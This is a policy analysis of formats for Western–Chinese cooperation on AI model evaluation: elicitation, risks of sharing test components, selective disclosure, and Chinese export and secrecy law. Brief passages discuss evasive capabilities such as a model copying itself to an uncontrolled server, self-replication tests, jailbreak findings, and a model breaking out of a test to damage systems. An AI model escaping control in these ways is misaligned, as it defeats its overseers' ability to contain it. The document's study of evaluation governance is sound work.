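# Limited cooperation with Chinese AI evaluators: formats short of full membership in the international evaluation network

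## Who tests AI models in China and in the West, and what network membership involves

In late 2023, governments began setting up public bodies to test advanced AI models. These bodies check, for instance, whether a model could help an amateur mount a cyberattack or whether its operators could lose control of it. Nine countries and the European Union now coordinate this work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the International Network). China, which builds some of the strongest models outside the United States, is not a member but has its own testers. The two sides could work together without full membership. A Chinese observer could attend technical meetings. Officials could compare test methods or sit on the same standards committees. Testers could examine the same published model, or each country could test its own models and report the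 results to the other. Third countries can host meetings, and scientists can talk without government involvement.

### What an evaluation consists of

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves. Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model would let a person with no training break into a company's network. The evaluator turns that question into tasks, such as breaking into a set of practice networks that each have a known weakness and a hidden file to steal. A test harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and tools and records what it does, then runs the model on each network with a command line and a time limit. Scoring is simple in this case because the model either got the file or did not, but scoring advice on chemistry requires expert graders or a second model as judge. The report gives the score, and a good report also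 gives the conditions under which the evaluator obtained it.

Those conditions matter because test results depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. A model with a one-in-five chance of breaking into a given network on a single attempt will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). Two careful evaluators could therefore report 20 percent and 89 percent for the same model on the same task. Neither figure is of much use without the number of attempts. Better instructions, better tools and more computing time also affect the score. An evaluator who puts little effort into elicitation will underestimate what a determined attacker could get the model to do.

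The International Network's first guidance document, which its members completed in 2026, divides the work in much the same way. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers the choice of objectives and benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), the settings under which a model generates its output, scoring criteria, elicitation and logs. Singapore's institute has written separately about the earlier choice between testing the bare model and testing the whole system, including the filters and tools that surround the model in a finished product. The two tests can give different results.

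A tester's options also depend on how the developer releases the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can then download the model without asking permission, run it in private, repeat a test exactly, and even retrain it to remove its refusals and see how it then behaves. The US evaluator has tested several Chinese open-weight models. Its page at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. NIST also records an April test of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

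A closed model stays on its developer's servers, so testers can reach it only through the developer's service and filters. The developer can change the model or the filters without notice and can read every question a tester sends. Serious testing therefore needs the developer's consent, especially before release. The US evaluator gets that consent through agreements, and CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for tests before and after release. Many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, while the leading American developers keep their best models closed. As a result, Western evaluators can already examine China's best published models without a Chinese partner, but Chinese evaluators have no comparable access to the best American models.

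### The British and American evaluators

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which opened as the AI Safety Institute, is larger than its American counterpart, CAISI. It started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff, according to *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Neither institute has direct regulatory powers. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and those Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI.

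The American evaluator began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had ordered federal agencies that September to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The center has stayed inside NIST, the standards agency of the Commerce Department, throughout.

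Its budget is small, and the published figures differ. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of November 8, gives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives the same figure for fiscal 2026 and each of the two previous years. But Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an essay of October 2026, put the center at $15 million and the British institute at nearly $90 million, which is consistent with Transformer's ratio of almost six to one. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million, so the disagreement is about the American figure. The $10 million figure seems more reliable, because FedScoop ties it to specific fiscal years. A bill before the House would raise the center's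 budget to $20 million.

The center is also in some disorder. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP also reported that the center no longer publishes its research, and according to Transformer, the halt on model assessments began in June. The halt cannot be total, because NIST has since announced incident response guidance under the center's new name.

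To a possible Chinese partner, the center's mandate probably matters more than its troubles. NIST has tasked it with evaluating U.S. and "adversary" AI systems, looking for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' models, and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. A Chinese evaluator would therefore be working with an American counterpart whose job includes examining Chinese models as a rival's products.

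### What members of the International Network do

The Network was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the US institute as chair. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met in San Diego in December 2025 and confirmed the present name, which replaces "safety" with "measurement, evaluation and science". The UK government's press release of December 9, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became Network Coordinator at the same time.

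Members can attend the Network's technical meetings, which it has lately held alongside the large machine-learning conferences. At the Seoul meeting in July 2026, the institutes showed one another their evaluation tools, including an engineering playbook from AISI, and compared the difficulties they had testing AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves). Companies and civil society groups also came, so attendance is not limited to members.

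Members can also take part in joint tests, in which several institutes run the same model under an agreed protocol, and they write the Network's guidance. Individual institutes also publish on questions the Network has left open. The Canadian institute wrote about how much evaluators should disclose, and the French institute wrote about what to test first when time, access and computing power are limited. The next round of guidance will emphasize agents. Most of this work is published on public websites, where Chinese evaluators can read it as easily as members can, but non-members don't take part in the earlier discussions where members decide which terms and settings everyone will use.

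Membership does not appear to give evaluators access to closed models. Evaluators get that access through their own agreements with developers, and the British and American institutes have a separate memorandum on sharing research and model testing. The UK government release and AISI's account of the Seoul meeting contain no voting rules, binding duties or obligation to hand over results. On that evidence, the Network is a technical working group with a coordinator, so China loses less by being absent, and a Chinese guest would gain less by attending, than the name might suggest.

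### The Chinese evaluators

China had no national institute to send when the Network formed. During 2024 several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be bidding for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese AI safety institute, as Singer and colleagues recount. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) made its debut in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Its Chinese name translates as "network", and that is the better description, because CnAISDA is a coalition of institutions that already existed. They include:

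- Tsinghua University in Beijing, which supplies the association's address, its telephone number and several of its leading figures, such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan;
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research center with government backing;
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory;
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology;
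- the China Center for Information Industry Development, which belongs to the same ministry and has so little to do with AI that Singer and colleagues could only guess at its role.

In June 2025 those researchers found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget, and its website existed only in English. It mainly represented China in conversations with foreign institutes and did not test models.

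Some of its members, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI, do test models. They check for output that the Chinese government considers harmful to the national image, and for dangers that Western evaluators look for, such as advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues add that the quality and nature of these tests are sometimes unclear. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by the researcher Zeng Yi, plays a similar role for the city of Beijing and also appears to evaluate Chinese models.

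The ministries hold the power over the companies. Lee and Hedlin name the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency) and the Ministry of Science and Technology, and they see no specialized central body with a mandate like CAISSI's. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, apparently the same essay in Slovene, adds that many of the most skilled experts work in private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models or internal logs. The government has meanwhile sent officials from the internet regulator and the planning agency to the laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models.

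CAISSI cannot compel a company either, but CAISSI and AISI each combine technical staff, a government mandate and working arrangements with developers in one office. In China, the institutes have the technical skill and the ministries have the authority, and no single office has both.

### Whom would one invite?

Whom to invite from China therefore depends on the purpose. For a meeting, CnAISDA is the obvious choice. It presents itself as China's version of an AI safety institute, and Singer and colleagues think a clear point of contact helps even if the association adds no new capacity. For test results, CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory would be better, because they have testers. BAAI has testers too, and Singapore has worked with it on adversarial testing, but the US government has put it on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organizations named there. Inviting BAAI would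 therefore be easy for Singapore but awkward for Washington. Only a ministry can make a commitment about what Chinese companies will do before they release a model. Which ministry stands behind CnAISDA is uncertain, though Singer and colleagues thought it might be the planning agency.

Canada and France also spread the work of their institutes across existing organizations, and both belong to the International Network, so CnAISDA's coalition structure is not itself an obstacle to membership. Unlike them, CnAISDA had no visible testing function and no clear tie to the state as of mid-2025. It may have gained staff since then, but Lee and Hedlin still found no central Chinese evaluator in October 2026.

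Diplomacy had not visibly settled the question by late November. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, a proposal described in Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who met on the subject beforehand, do not run evaluators. Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked how the text would define an incident and "who sits at each end". In Shenzhen, the leaders agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China now also has its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization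 in Shanghai, which has 29 founding members according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Kenya is one of them, according to AI Central's *China Plants The Flag*, and so belongs to both that organization and the international evaluation network.

### Two yardsticks

Whoever receives the invitation, any format short of membership raises the same two questions.

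The security risk is that a rival could gain from the contact, for example by learning a better way to draw dangerous abilities out of a model, obtaining a set of hazardous test questions, or finding out where the other side's safeguards break.

Shared evaluation practice means common terms, protocols and reporting that let each side interpret and reproduce the other's results. If a Chinese institute reports that a model broke into a test network 89 percent of the time, a British reader can do little with the figure without knowing that the model had ten attempts. The institute can disclose the number of attempts while revealing almost nothing sensitive.

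Evaluators already draw this kind of line within the International Network. According to AISI's summary, the Canadian institute wants evaluators to be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method but to withhold sensitive material, such as chemical, biological and cyber datasets and what they learn about jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards). Publishing this material could help people misuse a model, and it could spoil later tests if the questions ended up in training data. Evaluators can clearly share the number of attempts but not a file of questions about chemical weapons. Elicitation techniques are harder to classify because an evaluator may need them to reproduce a result, but they also show how to get more out of a model.

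## What a rival can learn from shared evaluation methods

Evaluators who work with a rival can reveal more than elicitation techniques, and they can also give the rival opportunities to cause harm. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) identifies four such risks and assesses how strongly each applies to four kinds of joint work on AI safety.

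### Four risks, and where they are smallest

Joint work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, because some safety research also makes models more useful. For example, developers train chatbots on human ratings of their answers, which makes the models both easier to control and better products. A government that wants to keep such gains to itself has a reason not to take part.

Joint work could also advance the rival's capabilities and reduce a leading country's advantage if the rival applies the results to its own models or gains knowledge and computing resources from the collaboration.

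A project could expose sensitive information about another strategic technology. For example, researchers need detailed knowledge of a country's networks to estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to them, and few governments would share that knowledge with a rival.

Finally, a partner could use the cooperation to do harm, by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides build or misusing computers that the other side lends.

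Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals will find it easier to cooperate on protocols and verification (ways of checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it) than on infrastructure and evaluations. A protocol mostly records what both sides already know, and nobody needs access to a model to write one. Verification can be limited to facts both sides have agreed to disclose. Infrastructure is harder because computers and software built for safety research also serve other research, and a partner could tamper with them. Evaluations are harder because they can involve elicitation, sensitive subjects and access to the models under test.

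They caution that even the easier areas carry some risk, since governments can use talks on protocols to push rules that favor their own companies. They don't think rivals should avoid cooperating on infrastructure and evaluations, and they don't claim that their four risks cover everything. They left the specific benefits of each area for later research, so a government can't use their ranking to judge whether a particular exchange is worth its risk. They rely on argument and historical examples and don't measure what a rival would gain.

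All 22 authors work at Western institutions, and a Chinese list of risks would probably look different. The American evaluator's job includes looking for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' models, so a Chinese institute might worry most about how the American side would use anything it learned about a Chinese model's weaknesses.

### How the four risks apply to evaluations

Bucknall and colleagues think that cooperation on evaluations is unlikely to directly advance AI capabilities worldwide, because an evaluation measures a model without improving it. Cooperation could still advance them indirectly, since developers like to beat hard tests and a new test of some ability can draw effort toward that ability. That effort is welcome if the test measures safety.

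They see a larger risk that evaluators will advance the rival's capabilities. Developers can use elicitation techniques directly to make a model more capable. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability a score to aim for.

Whether evaluators expose sensitive information depends on the subject. A joint test of a model's ability to attack computer networks might require each side to reveal what it knows about such attacks, while a joint test of how often a model makes false or biased statements would not. The risk of harm also depends on the form of cooperation. Two institutes that write test questions together give each other few opportunities to do harm, but an institute that takes part in a joint test may get privileged access to the other's systems and to the models.

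Bucknall and colleagues therefore think rivals could cooperate on parts of evaluation too. Rivals could study why test scores are unreliable, for example because a model has seen the questions in training, or work on the basic theory of measuring AI. They could also test models in many languages, which requires speakers and cultural knowledge that no single country has.

### A cyber evaluation in six parts

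Most exchanges would involve only part of an evaluation. In one test, for example, a model tries to break into practice networks and steal a hidden file from each. The test consists of terms, a protocol, a harness, a set of tasks, elicitation settings and results. Bucknall and colleagues did not rate these parts separately, so the ratings below apply their four risks to each part.

| Part of the test | Capabilities everywhere | Rival's capabilities | Sensitive information | Way to do harm |
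|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | none | none | none | none |
| Protocol | none | low | low, if general | none |
| Harness | low | low | low | real, for whoever installs it |
| Task set | low | medium | high, if it uses secret weaknesses | low |
| Elicitation settings | medium | high | medium | low |
| Results | low | medium | high, for unreleased models | medium, if they show how safeguards failed |

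Shared evaluation terms define what counts as an attempt and a success. Suppose a model tries 50 times to break into a practice network and succeeds 9 times, and the network crashes during 5 of the failures. An evaluator who counts the crashed runs will report 18 percent, and one who discards them will report 20 percent. Agreeing on a rule removes the difference without teaching anyone anything about hacking. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr 2025) lists evaluation standards and definitions of AI incidents among the "no brainers" for the British and American institutes to share with the rest of the International Network.

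The protocol is almost as safe to share. It fixes the number of attempts, the time limit, the tools the model may use and the scoring rule. The risk grows with the level of detail, since a very specific protocol for a national security subject could show how a government thinks about an attack. The choice of subject can also reveal information. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), which examines what American and Chinese experts can safely discuss in unofficial talks, points out that if one side says a developer has started testing for a particular danger, the other side may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the developer's models are close to it. An institute that suddenly proposed a protocol for an unfamiliar danger would prompt the same guess.

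Sharing a harness is unusual because the risk falls mainly on the receiver. AISI's harness, Inspect, and Project Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, are general tools, and members of the International Network used both in a pilot joint test. Bucknall and colleagues think that such tools probably expose nothing sensitive. Research software could also help people build stronger models, but they expect it to add little to the many tools that developers already have. But a harness runs commands on the receiving evaluator's computers, close to the model under test, so a hidden backdoor could give its author a way into a closed model that a company had lent for testing. For verification software, Bucknall and colleagues suggest building it in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. The same approach would suit a harness, so a published harness is safer to accept from a rival than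 one sent privately.

The task set can be harmless or very sensitive, depending on how the evaluator built it. Practice networks with well-known weaknesses would tell a Chinese institute little. A set that used unpublished weaknesses, or copied the layout of a real power company's network, would contain instructions for an attack. Even a harmless-looking set would let a rival measure its progress in training a model to hack. Sharing the tasks could also spoil them for later tests.

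Running evaluation tasks on a closed model can reveal them to its developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy as much as developers do, and that existing methods protect evaluators especially poorly. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of secure environments that keep test data private, so the problem may be solvable. But a Chinese institute that ran its best cyber tasks through an American company's service would be revealing them to that company, and a Western evaluator testing a closed Chinese model would have the same problem.

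What a rival learns from evaluation results depends largely on whether the model is already public. A rival can test an open-weight model itself, so a score for one reveals more about the evaluator's skill than about the model. A score for an unreleased model reveals how far its developer has progressed. Thurnherr would by default withhold pre-release results from the Network until the model is out, though close allies might still exchange them bilaterally. Thurnherr puts results shared after release in a "gray area", along with detailed evaluation methods, partly because leaked results could steer a competitor toward research it had not thought promising.

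Another reason, separate from the four risks, is that a company may stop cooperating with its own country's institute if it learns that its secrets have been shared abroad. The British and American institutes depend on companies' consent, so they could lose access at home after a careless exchange with China.

A score also reveals much less than a log, and two institutes could exchange scores without exchanging logs. The log of a successful run records each command the model gave, so it contains the attack itself and much of the elicitation.

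Thurnherr was writing about friendly governments, and sharing material in the gray area would presumably be riskier with China. The "no brainers" don't change much, because a definition of "attempt" is harmless whoever has it. Thurnherr also co-wrote the paper on rivals, which has 22 authors, so the agreement between the two works is not independent confirmation.

### Why elicitation is the most sensitive part

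Elicitation poses a difficulty because a method that makes a model better at breaking into practice networks will probably make it better at breaking into real ones.

Suppose better elicitation raises a model's chance of breaking into a network from 5 percent to 20 percent per attempt. The evaluator has learned that the model is more dangerous than it looked. An attacker who used the same method on real networks of similar difficulty would need 5 attempts on average to break in, instead of 20. The chance of at least one success in 10 attempts would rise from about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40) to about 89 percent.

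Bucknall and colleagues give a harmless example of a testing method that developers adopted. Researchers found that a short, general instruction about how to reason greatly improved models' performance on many tasks. It was useful to testers, and some developers have since built it into the standing instructions of their reasoning models. A method that works only for designing weapons would pass from testing into use in the same way.

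Guest and Williams distinguish offensive capabilities, such as knowing how to build a biological weapon, from evasive ones, which would help a model escape human control, such as copying itself to a server its developer doesn't run. They think sharing methods for testing evasive capabilities is safer. A rival could use an offensive capability against the country that helped elicit it, but it is hard to see what a rival would gain from a model that escapes everyone's control, including the rival's.

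Evaluation methods do not divide cleanly into those that are safe to share and those that could help a rival. Guest and Williams note that METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI agents, has studied whether models can replicate themselves, and that its methods might help anyone who wants to build a better agent. Some testing advice also applies only to models above a certain level of capability, so an institute that offers it implies that it has worked with such a model.

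Keeping evaluation methods secret can weaken a hostile rival, but it can also make accidents more likely. Guest and Williams note that a country may prefer a rival that can't measure its own offensive capabilities, because a government that doesn't know what its models can do will find it harder to plan around them. But they also expect good testing to prevent accidents, since few developers would release a model they knew to be dangerous.

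They accept that sharing even offensive tests could serve a country's own security if the rival were likely enough to cause an accident and unlikely enough to attack, but they don't estimate how likely that combination is. People who disagree about sharing elicitation methods with China often disagree about that likelihood, and facts about testing won't settle it. The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when it shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonation.

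Evaluators can separate elicitation settings that describe effort from those that describe method. Effort includes the number of attempts, the hours spent, the computing budget and whether the testers retrained the model. Sharing these details lets a reader judge how seriously to take a score without learning how to get it.

If an institute publishes a score but withholds its methods, readers can't reproduce the score. Suppose AISI reports 20 percent for an open-weight model, and a Chinese institute repeats the test with the same tasks, budget and number of attempts and gets 8 percent. The Chinese institute can't tell whether AISI had a better method or its own staff made a mistake. That loss of shared practice is probably worth accepting for a cyber test, but there is little reason to withhold the methods for a test of false statements, because they have no obvious use in an attack.

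### Openness with selective disclosure

Members of the International Network had already faced this problem among themselves. In early 2026, UK AISI included the question of what evaluators should and should not share in its list of open questions from the Network's discussions with the AI industry. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, posted that July, recommends that evaluators publish as much as they can by default and make deliberate exceptions, a practice it calls selective disclosure.

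At a minimum, the institute would have evaluators publish:

- the purpose of the test and the kind of user it represents, for instance an ordinary customer or a criminal;
- the method, including how the evaluator calculated the score and, where a second model did the scoring, that model's version and instructions;
- the version and settings of the model or system under test;
- the uncertainty in the result and the test's known limits;
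- any conflict of interest, including the evaluator's relationship with the developer.

The advice on uncertainty would be especially useful to institutes that distrust each other. The Canadian institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. If an evaluator repeated the test with similar questions, the score could plausibly fall between 74 and 89 percent. A second model that scored 87 might therefore be no better. If a British and a Chinese institute published such ranges, they would be less likely to suspect bad faith when their scores differed by an amount that chance could explain.

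Declaring conflicts of interest would be more awkward. CAICT would have to say that it belongs to the ministry responsible for the industry whose products it tests. The American evaluator would have to say that the Commerce Department has told it to help secure American dominance of international standards. Both facts are already public, so stating them would do little harm, and readers on the other side could take them into account when weighing the results.

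The exceptions to sharing are dangerous datasets, findings about how to defeat a model's safeguards, and part of every test set. Instead of sharing a dangerous dataset, evaluators can describe how they built and checked it, and perhaps include invented examples. The secret part of a test set has to be large because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. Evaluators still disagree about how large it should be.

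The institute also distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand a result. Trusted actors, such as governments, evaluation networks and oversight bodies, can get more under suitable controls. Developers may need the full details of a weakness to fix it.

The institute's post covers misuse and spoiled tests but does not discuss rival states. Its example of a trustworthy government institution is a member of the International Network. CnAISDA is not a member, so a cautious Western evaluator would treat it as part of the public. Under the Canadian rules, the public still gets the purpose, method, settings and uncertainty, which is most of what an outside evaluator needs to interpret a score. A Chinese institute would not get the dangerous tasks or the details of successful attacks.

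The rules give a strange result for Chinese models. If the American evaluator found a way past the safeguards of a DeepSeek model, the Canadian reasoning would support sending the details to DeepSeek, because the developer can repair the safeguards. CAICT and CnAISDA would not get the same details unless Western governments decided to trust them. The repair would help only future versions, since DeepSeek can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

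### What a capable rival already has

Chinese developers work on improving their models' performance every day, so a Western test may show them little they don't already know. All of these precautions assume that a rival would learn something new.

Some evaluation methods are already public. Chinese evaluators can use Inspect and Moonshot without asking anyone. They can also read AISI's engineering playbook and the International Network's 2026 guidance, which includes advice on elicitation. METR's researchers have published their practices for testing agents. American and Chinese researchers also write AI safety papers together. Bucknall and colleagues cite figures showing that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers in the field, although most American papers have no foreign co-author.

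This evidence is strong for terms, protocols and general harnesses. A government that refused to discuss them with China would be protecting material that its own institutes have published online. Some general advice on elicitation that a cautious official might have kept private when Guest and Williams wrote in 2024 has also since appeared in official guidance.

The evidence is much weaker for the other parts. Public guidance explains how to do elicitation, but that doesn't show that a reader could match an experienced team. Evaluators deliberately keep their dangerous task sets unpublished, so the public record can't show whether a rival has equivalents. A rival is least likely to know what the British and American institutes learned by testing closed American models, such as which methods worked on the strongest models and where the safeguards failed.

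Thurnherr, Guest and Williams, and Bucknall and colleagues stress the risks and describe plausible ways for a rival to benefit, but they don't measure how much an exchange between evaluators has helped anyone either. Their best evidence is that elicitation can raise scores sharply, which shows that the methods are valuable but not that Chinese developers lack them.

Institutes on both sides can test the same versions of open-weight models to find out how much they could learn from each other about elicitation. If both used the same terms, tasks and number of attempts, similar scores would suggest that neither has much to teach the other. A large gap would suggest that one side does, and would justify more caution about sharing methods. The comparison would need only a shared protocol and a harmless task set, but each government would also learn how good the other's testers are.

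## Chinese and American law on sharing models and test data

A Chinese institute could break the law by joining an exchange with a Western evaluator that it judged harmless. Six sets of Chinese rules affect what an institute or company may send abroad, and several agencies enforce them, including the internet regulator and the Ministry of State Security. An American evaluator faces fewer rules about test data, but the Commerce Department can cut off foreigners' access to a model at short notice. Congress has also restricted other federal science agencies' work with China.

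### Data and secrets

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in effect since September 2021, bars organizations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without the approval of the competent Chinese authority. Because the rule depends on who receives the data, even a harmless table of scores would need approval before going to a foreign court. Authorities can fine an organization up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) if a violation has serious consequences.

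AISI has no regulatory powers, so Article 36 probably doesn't apply to it. CAISI doesn't regulate anyone either, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which enforces American export controls. The EU is a harder case because its AI Office, which takes part in the International Network, enforces the EU's AI Act against model developers. Article 36 doesn't define its term for law enforcement, *zhifa*, which commonly includes the work of administrative agencies. A Chinese laboratory might therefore be free to send a file to London but need approval to send the same file to Brussels. Article 36 doesn't name the approving authority.

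The same law also restricts "important data", whoever receives it. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the internet regulator defines this broadly as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Ministries and regions draw up the detailed lists. Anyone sending important data abroad must first pass the regulator's security assessment.

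Rules the regulator issued in March 2024 made that trigger clearer. A company doesn't have to submit data for assessment as important data unless an authority has told it that the data is important or has published a notice saying so. The rules also exempt data from academic cooperation if it contains no personal information or important data. A score sheet should be easy to share under these rules, but a set of cyber tasks that copied a real power company's network might not be, since energy officials could well have listed such data as important.

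Under China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, the government body or institution that produces information decides whether it is secret and at which of three levels. The secrecy administration settles disputes. Science and technology is one of the categories the law lists. Whether the law applies is fairly clear when a document carries a secrecy mark, although the secrecy administration can require an institution to correct a classification.

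The 2024 revision also requires state bodies and institutions to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would do some harm if they leaked. This matters more for CAICT, which tests models as part of its official work, than for a private developer, which would mainly have to worry about tests it ran for the government.

The Counter-Espionage Law has the vaguest scope. Since its revision in 2023, espionage has included illegally providing foreign organizations with state secrets, intelligence or other documents and data "related to national security and interests". The Ministry of State Security enforces the law. In criminal cases the secrecy authorities determine whether material is a state secret or intelligence, but the law has no comparable procedure for other documents and data. It also has no license that an institute could apply for in advance. Because the law covers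 only illegal sharing, an exchange that complied with every other rule should be protected, though this isn't explicit in the law. A cautious institute would want written approval from a ministry before sending anything about a model's ability to attack networks.

### Software flaws and the Z.ai ledger

The most direct obstacle to a joint cyber test comes from rules on software vulnerabilities that China's industry ministry, internet regulator and police ministry issued in 2021. A company must report a flaw in its product to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it. Anyone else who finds a flaw generally may not publish it before the maker has a fix, and may not publish or provide tools made specially to exploit it. They also may not give unpublished information about the flaw to any foreign organization or person except the product's maker.

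The ban on sending flaws abroad is usually easy to apply, because it depends on whether the flaw is public. It is less clear whether a jailbreak counts as a flaw in a "network product", since the drafters had ordinary software and hardware in mind. If it does, a Chinese institute that found an unpublished jailbreak of an American model could tell the developer but not AISI.

In August 2026 Z.ai launched a public ledger of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, alongside the model itself, as eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported. The company had trained GLM-5.3 to find and exploit such flaws, and it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

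The ledger's front page, *披露账本* ("disclosure ledger"), showed a total of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects on August 14. Z.ai rated 1,097 of the flaws critical or high in severity. It marked 53 of the total as public and the other 2,383 as undisclosed. All six entries on display were public flaws with numbers from CVE, the international catalogue of vulnerabilities, and five also had numbers from CNNVD, a Chinese state database.

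Z.ai later took the ledger down. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reported in the newsletter *AI Under Heaven* that the ledger was gone and that Z.ai's website now promises to publish future findings through state databases. He sees the change as evidence that Chinese companies can disclose only as much as the government lets them. He cites no government order, so Z.ai may have acted on an instruction or on legal advice.

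The 2021 rules would explain the removal if the ledger revealed anything about the undisclosed flaws. Z.ai claimed that the ledger listed only public ones, according to Colville. But *披露账本* linked to "all 2,436" entries, so the ledger probably held at least a line about each undisclosed flaw. Even a line that named only the affected software could show an attacker where to look. A total alone would not, but the rules don't specify how much detail about a flaw counts as vulnerability information. A foreign evaluator could have used the totals to judge how well GLM-5.3 finds flaws, but now has to rely on what the state databases publish.

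Under measures China issued in 2025, companies must also report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but don't have to tell the public, as Colville notes. If a model broke out of a test and damaged another company's systems, a foreign institute might hear about it only if the Chinese government chose to pass it on.

### Export controls and the October 2026 draft

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers military, nuclear and dual-use items, including technology and technical data. Exporters need a license from the Commerce Ministry for dual-use items on a control list. They also need one for unlisted items if they know, or should know, that the export could endanger national security or help someone build weapons of mass destruction or commit terrorism. Giving a controlled item to a foreigner inside China also counts as an export. The lists are fairly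 precise, but deciding whether an unlisted item needs a license requires a judgment about risk. Test scores are unlikely to need a license under either rule, but a working attack on industrial control systems might need one even if it is unlisted.

A separate catalogue lists the technologies that China prohibits or restricts for export. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), nobody may export the prohibited technologies under any circumstances, while other laws govern how officials review exports of the restricted ones. Under the regulations on technology trade, an exporter of restricted technology must obtain a letter of intent before starting substantive negotiations with the foreign side, and then a license once it has a contract. Two institutes planning an exchange that involved restricted technology would therefore need official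 permission before negotiating the terms.

On October 16, 2026, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue, 6 as prohibited and 17 as restricted. Those additions are only a draft, but a duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect the same day. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Beijing law firm's guide to the draft, lists the triggers. An exporter must register before it:

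- transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
- licenses it for use abroad, for example by licensing model weights;
- comes under the ownership or control of a foreign entity;
- does anything else that the Commerce Ministry specifies.

The exporter has to judge for itself whether its technology is on the list.

The draft restricts the core technology of a large model that passes any one of three thresholds. Core technology includes the weights, key checkpoints (saved versions from training), source code, architecture and training methods. Two of the thresholds are training with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and having at least 2 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that no released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold by October 20 and that four had passed the parameter threshold,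 including Moonshot's Kimi K3.

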